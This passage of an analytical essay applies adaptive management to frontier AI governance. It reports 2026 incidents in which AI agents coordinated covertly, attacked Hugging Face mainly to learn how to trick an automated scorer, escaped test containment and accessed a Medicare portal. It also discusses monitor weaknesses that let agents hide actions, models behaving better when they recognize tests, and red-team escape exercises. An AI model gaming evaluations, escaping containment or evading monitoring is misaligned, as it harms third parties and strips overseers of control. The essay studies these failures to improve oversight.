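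Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as the result of more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In one respect it was, because the company had hoped the industry would come to agree on the risks and changed the policy when this did not happen. But a farmer who finds that the neighbours won't reduce their phosphorus has not learned that the lake can absorb more. Likewise, competition had made restraint harder without making the models any less dangerous.

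Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months, after four in the previous two and a half years. It now relies on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Frequent revision is part of adaptive management, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a developer has broken its own rules. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

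Without a firm pledge, the decision to pause is left to whoever is in charge when the sacrifice has to be made. Judging by the model of regulators with a present bias, that person would tend to put it off. Developers paused several times in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

### How long the errors took to find

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, on a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated and found that the agents were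 mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Other incidents came to light in the following weeks. OpenAI's systems had gained access to a Medicare portal in June. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The last row of the table shows a case from September, after OpenAI had changed its monitoring.

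| Event | Discovery by the developer | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July, mostly from the 11th | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | limits on agents' tools at once, and a two-week pause in some training |
| OpenAI systems gain access to a Medicare portal, 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | a review of past activity, already under way |
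| Anthropic models breach three organizations, from April | by 30 July | 30 July | a halt to outside cyber tests, and a pause of several weeks in riskier training |
| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet, 20 September | within 15 minutes | by 25 September | an 11-day pause for the most capable models |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the main attack to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face had found the attack first and ended it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys in its own investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned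 that Hugging Face already had.

The Medicare case took much longer. OpenAI learned of the access after six to eleven weeks. The government learned of it after twelve weeks, at least ten days after OpenAI did.

OpenAI received warnings before the July attack. In late May an internal team noticed that agents in testing were reaching the internet without permission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

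That alert came 11 days before the attack began. Stopping an evaluation is quick, so OpenAI had more than enough time to act, but its staff misjudged what they were seeing and made the wrong decision. The cod fishery also failed because of a wrong decision, although its minister knew what the scientists recommended. OpenAI later accepted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

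### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new arrangements. Before July, the company monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every test in which models used tools. Now automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it writes each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

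The new rule requires staff to have a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June they had needed one to stop. Boettiger and Hastings had argued that the bar for an alarm should depend on whether a missed warning or a false alarm does more harm, and OpenAI has lowered the bar, as the July attack would suggest it should. The lower bar means more false alarms, and OpenAI warns that safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models.

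To check the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped from their closed test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers built the system after studying that attack. Replaying a known failure also can't show how often the system would miss a new kind of failure or raise a false alarm. Researchers made the same mistake when they tested early warning signals only on lakes known to have shifted.

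The September incident was a fairer test because nobody had planned it. A model in training used a fault in the setup of the internet's address system to get limited access to the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Two months earlier, OpenAI had taken nine days to find a problem. But containment had failed again, about three weeks after the company restarted its largest training run under security it considered adequate.

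### Pauses and restarts

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems until it could check each kind of work. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

The September incident led to a broader pause. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults the agents had found and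 resumed training on 1 October. It has since added controls that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

This exercise came closer to active adaptive management than anything else developers did in 2026, and it tested the remedy, not how dangerous a model could become before something went wrong. The results still came mostly from the company. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood describe several further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

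Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still lists it among the models held back. It also says that models now train without live internet access and must pass a safety review before each new stage. In September, the company called for developers to document the case for safety before continuing any advanced training run, though OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the full version of this as an aspiration.

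Outsiders have begun to play a larger part in overseeing AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and monitoring from inside the company. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". If the evaluators can publish unwelcome findings, they could provide the independent measure that the cod fishery lacked.

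The most recent proposals again address competition between developers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI wants common standards requiring every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed limit. OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a disadvantage and that it could not know whether competitors applied comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and says the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

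A shared limit would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone if someone enforced it, but OpenAI's proposal leaves enforcement undecided. The limit would also need a common measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published so far.

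### Limits of the tests

All these arrangements depend on measuring what models can do, and some of the best-known tests have nearly reached the limit of what they can measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully in half of its attempts. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Models with time horizons of 30 and 100 hours might therefore get similar results.

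OpenAI had this problem with Astra, which scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. The company also suspected that some of the answers had been in the model's training data. It built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about. Developers can replace a test like this, but each replacement takes time, and results from the old and new tests are not directly comparable. Replacing tests therefore interrupts the kind of long record that was one of the main strengths of the duck-hunting programme.

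Measuring how a model will behave is even harder. OpenAI gave models hard tasks like those in the July evaluation, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but such tests can miss rare behaviour. If Astra had passed 100 of them, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or about 36 agents in a group of 1,200. In July one agent worked out how to get data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using its method. A low rate in tests of single agents is therefore weak evidence of what a large group will do. Astra's good results also did not carry over to its successor, the model that OpenAI shelved.

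Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave better because of it. Suppose a safe model always passes a test, an unsafe one passes 10 per cent of the time, and the developer thinks the two are equally likely. A pass then raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 91 per cent. If the unsafe model recognizes half of all tests and always passes those, a single pass raises the chance to only 65 per cent. If it recognizes every test, the chance stays at 50 per cent no matter how many times the model passes.

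A lake has no such ability. Its phosphorus readings may be noisy, but the noise does not depend on whether anyone is sampling. The nearest parallel is the cod fishery, where catch rates stayed high as the stock shrank.

Developers partly avoid this by monitoring models during real work and reading the models' written reasoning. But OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so it loses accuracy when a manager would most need it.

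### Correction before harm or after it

On a favourable reading, adaptive management worked faster for AI in 2026 than it ever did for rivers or fisheries. The managers of Glen Canyon Dam took sixteen years to go from their first test flood to a lasting rule. Between July and October, OpenAI found that its monitoring was inadequate, rebuilt it, saw its containment fail again and changed its training environment. Developers published much of what went wrong, and OpenAI let outsiders examine about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' reasoning and actions.

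Less favourably, the large corrections came only after harm to others. OpenAI did not change its practice in response to the warnings of May and June, but it did in response to the attack. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The harm stayed limited partly by luck. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but they mostly sought information about a test, and the company could shut them out and cancel the stolen credentials. If the damage had doubled every day, it would have grown about 500-fold in nine days.

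The two readings are compatible because they describe different stages. Developers learned quickly from failures that people could repair, as Holling's "safe to fail" policies require. None of the incidents was a regime shift, so the record does not show what developers would do if the first clear failure were one that people could not repair. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer will act on a test result before anyone outside the company is hurt. But it came two months after the Hugging Face attack, and nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have held the model back if the attack had not happened.

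## What can be done about AI thresholds that give no usable warning?

The main objection to managing AI adaptively concerns failures that people cannot repair. It has three premises:

- Some regime shifts brought by AI will give no usable warning.
- People will not be able to reverse them.
- Adaptive management corrects a policy only after its results appear.

If all three are true, the correction comes too late for those shifts. Anyone who wants to defend the method has to reject one of the premises or find a way to manage that doesn't depend on it.

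### Where the objection comes from

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His remedy for this dilemma was to prefer technologies and policies whose mistakes people could correct easily, much as Holling and colleagues had recommended for environmental policy in 1978.

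In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues apply the dilemma to AI. They fear that AI's full risks may become a political priority only once society relies on it too heavily to change course. Laws change in small steps, while the computing power used to train AI had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also warn that policymakers might panic about a new ability and pass rules that make matters worse in the long run.

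Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, expected signs that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) was approaching, but thought that people would always be able to argue about what the signs meant. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thought AI would never have the equivalent of a fire alarm, which is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is but gets people to respond because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

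He added that even experts may not see a breakthrough coming. Two years before he achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years away. These examples leave out technologies that arrived later than experts predicted. Events in 2026 also fit his account only partly. According to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI all said they supported slowing down. Voicing support for a slowdown had become respectable, but governments did not agree to act.

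The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed, while acting too early may entrench measures that don't work. Recommending earlier action is therefore not enough to answer the objection.

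### Slowing the driver

If AI improves more slowly, people have longer to see the results of one step before taking the next. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for slower progress, because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of agents might do. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argued that an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk.

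Slowing down makes it less likely that a correction will come too late, and it doesn't require anyone to know where a threshold is. If speed alone would cause the shift, going slowly enough removes the danger. If the danger comes from reaching a certain level of ability, slowing down only delays it, and the benefit depends on how people use the time.

The time available also depends on which developers slow down. If only some do, they can postpone the first crossing of a dangerous threshold by no more than their lead over the others. Suppose a group of developers is 12 months ahead of its rivals and 12 months from a dangerous level of ability. If the group halves its speed, it reaches that level after 24 months instead of 12, at the same time as rivals working at full speed. Slowing further would gain nothing, because the rivals would get there first.

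Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. At best, that matches the low end of the year or two he hoped for. If the Chinese developers depend on copying the leaders, they would slow down when the leaders did, and the limit would be looser. Amodei also wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. This may make the international coordination he proposes harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development".

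In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next. Anthropic already waits 14 days, though it exempts safety work.

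Burtsev's equation gives a rough estimate of a waiting period's effect. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 2, improvements took six months to feed back into research and a gain in ability doubled in about 16 months. If a waiting period adds 90 days to those six months, doubling takes about 19 months, while adding 14 days delays it by only about two weeks. Neither wait changes the reproduction number, so a gain that would have kept growing still does. The main benefit is that people get a regular interval to study each model before using it to build another.

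Some opponents think pacing goes too far. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute that develops open-source AI, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. President Trump rejects a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest with China. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident, which would mean that legal limits arrive only after the kind of harm they should prevent.

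Others think that pacing does too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that others will copy its safety practices. He argues that the strategy also makes others race harder, and that the practices are still inadequate.

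Even a binding limit would work only if outsiders could see how fast each company was progressing, including on unreleased models. This is why Amodei's first step is to give independent evaluators much the same access as employees.

### Acting well below the feared level

A developer can also set a trigger low enough to leave time to respond even if there is no warning just before the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did something similar in 2025. The developers added safeguards as a precaution because their new models had set off early alerts, or because they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a capability threshold.

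In the theory for lakes and fisheries, the safety margin depends on the size of random shocks. For AI, how much a dangerous ability grows during the response matters at least as much. If the ability doubled every four months, for example, it would double during a four-month response.

| Time needed to respond | Highest safe trigger, as a share of the feared level |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% |
| 6 months | 35% |
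| 1 year | 13% |
| 2 years | 1.6% |

If developers test only every four months, they have to halve these figures, because the ability may double between tests. A company can restrict access to a model within days, so it can set a fairly high trigger. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would have to start while the ability still looked harmless.

Early triggers are also a partial answer to Yudkowsky. By his own account, a fire alarm works because people have agreed on what it means, not because it is accurate. If a law required certain safeguards whenever a model passed a specified test, everyone would know when to act, even if they still disagreed about how dangerous the model was. They would have to argue earlier, about which test to use.

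This method does not depend on a warning from the shift itself, but people must be able to name a level they fear and measure how close a model is to it. That is difficult for cyberattacks and much harder for dependence on AI, because nobody has proposed a level at which dependence becomes dangerous.

Large jumps in ability between models are a further problem. If each new model has eight times the ability of the last, a model just below a trigger set at 13 per cent of the feared level could have a successor that reaches that level. Tests during training would help, provided the developer can stop training quickly. Very low triggers also go off for many harmless models, which costs money and gives developers a reason to raise the triggers. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before it releases a model.

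### Limiting how much is exposed

Staged deployment gives a new system to a small group first and expands its use only if nothing goes wrong. Elon Musk suggested a version of this in response to Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

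Suppose a model has a fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000. Releasing it to 100 million people at once would harm about 10,000 of them. A trial with 30,000 users would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing the fault and harm about three people. With only 1,000 users, the chance would be about 10 per cent. The first stage of a release therefore has to be large enough to reveal rare faults but small enough for people to repair the damage.

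Separation also limits exposure. If ten hospitals use unrelated systems, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is almost zero. If they all rely on one model, and any fault disables it everywhere, that chance rises to 5 per cent. For real systems the chance lies in between, because different developers use similar data and methods. Separation also costs more, since each hospital loses some of the savings from sharing a system. LaForge and colleagues favour a wider network of public research centres partly because they think relying on a few companies could weaken the feedbacks that would correct harmful uses.

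Both methods give reason to doubt the premise that people can't go back. A developer can withdraw a model from a trial, and a country that still has other systems can return to them. Neither works if the developer has published the model's weights.

Staged deployment can miss feedbacks that begin only when most people use a technology. In the earlier example of skilled workers and AI, colleges closed their courses after most firms had switched to AI. If only 1 per cent of firms took part in a trial, colleges would keep their courses open and those firms could switch back easily. Observers would then wrongly expect the same of the whole economy.

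Controls on public release also don't cover what happens inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and AI can speed up AI research without any customer using it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a form of staging that does apply inside the company. Amodei also wants developers to assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally.

### Building the capacity to absorb harm

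Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), argue that controlling developers will become less practical as more of them reach a given level of AI capability. They recommend measures to avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and remedy their effects. Against cyberattacks, for example, a society could restrict the most dangerous tools, repair software faster and keep working backups. Bengio and colleagues also think prevention will sometimes fail, and that society therefore needs to be able to absorb shocks and recover.

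The lag between the leading AI models and the rest can turn one developer's progress into a warning for everyone else. Bellamy estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that gap is typical, defenders with early access to a leading model have about six months to repair the software flaws it finds before similar models become widely available. Slowing only the leaders would shorten this period, so efforts to pace AI development can conflict with efforts to build resilience.

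Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, made resilience their main policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone. Resilience is attractive when people disagree about AI's future, since secure hospitals and power grids are useful whether or not AI research accelerates.

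Resilience can also reduce hysteresis. In the example of skilled workers, firms would not go back to employing people until the price of AI rose above 160. If the government had kept enough courses open that skilled work cost only 115 after the switch, firms would go back once the price of AI rose above 115. The courses would look wasteful in every year that nobody needed them, so a government with a present bias would be tempted to cut them.

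There is little evidence yet about which measures work. Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance*, want governments to treat resilience as a basic principle when designing institutions. They draw on Holling and on research into adaptive governance, but their argument is conceptual, and they don't test any particular measure.

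Crossing a threshold need not do lasting damage to a resilient society, but resilience requires people to notice harm when it happens and keep the means of recovering from it. A gradual loss of human influence could undermine both. People might absorb each small failure easily and miss the longer trend, while losing the skills and political power they would need to recover. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. A society that absorbed harm by handing more work to AI might be steadier in the short run but less resilient in Holling's sense.

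### Deciding the next step in advance

Flood planners in London have a method for preparing for a change whose future speed is unknown. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The planners assumed that the sea would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100 but kept the plan adaptable to a rise of 2.7 metres. They set out a sequence of possible actions instead of committing to one set of defences for the whole century. The actions ranged from maintaining and raising the existing walls to building a new barrier, and the planners worked out when each decision would be due. They also chose ten indicators to monitor, including sea level and the condition of the defences.

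Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed this kind of planning into a general method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners work out the conditions under which each policy would no longer meet its aims. They then choose signposts, measurements that show whether those conditions are approaching, and prepare the next action before the current one fails.

Suppose a flood wall can cope with a sea-level rise of 80 centimetres and takes 30 years to replace. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, work has to begin when it has risen by 65 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, work has to begin at 50 centimetres. The planners don't need to predict the rate, provided that they measure it and revise the start date. In 2023 the agency revised the plan, moving the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

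With this method, managers ask when their own defences will fail instead of when the system will change. Nobody may know when AI will become uncontrollable, but a company can find out when its present controls stop working. For example, it could plant faults in AI-written code and count how many its human reviewers miss. It might decide in advance to run AI-written code only in isolated systems if they miss more than 5 per cent, until a better check is ready. The company would then learn from a failed check rather than from the harm that the check should prevent.

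AI safety frameworks already fix some responses in advance. A pathway adds a sequence of later actions and keeps them available, as planners reserve land for a future barrier. For society as a whole, LaForge and colleagues support a proposal by Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen for a Global AI Observatory. It would record incidents and identify the events and measurements that show when risk has become unacceptable.

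The Thames is an easier case than AI. Sea level changes slowly, tide gauges measure it reliably, and it isn't affected by the plan. An AI company's controls may become useless within a single generation of models, and its models may behave differently when they recognize a test. The method avoids having to find the system's threshold, but it still depends on accurate checks of the defences and on the next action taking effect before those defences fail.

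Later actions can also become impossible while planners wait. Reserved land stays available, but a hospital can no longer run without AI once nobody there remembers how. One signpost could therefore be how hard it is to go back to working without AI. Hospitals, banks and government offices could run without AI for one day each year and record which services stopped and how long they took to restore. If those times lengthened, managers would have a reason to restore the lost skills, even if nobody knew how close a threshold was. A drill at one hospital would understate the difficulty, because its suppliers and neighbouring hospitals would still be using AI.
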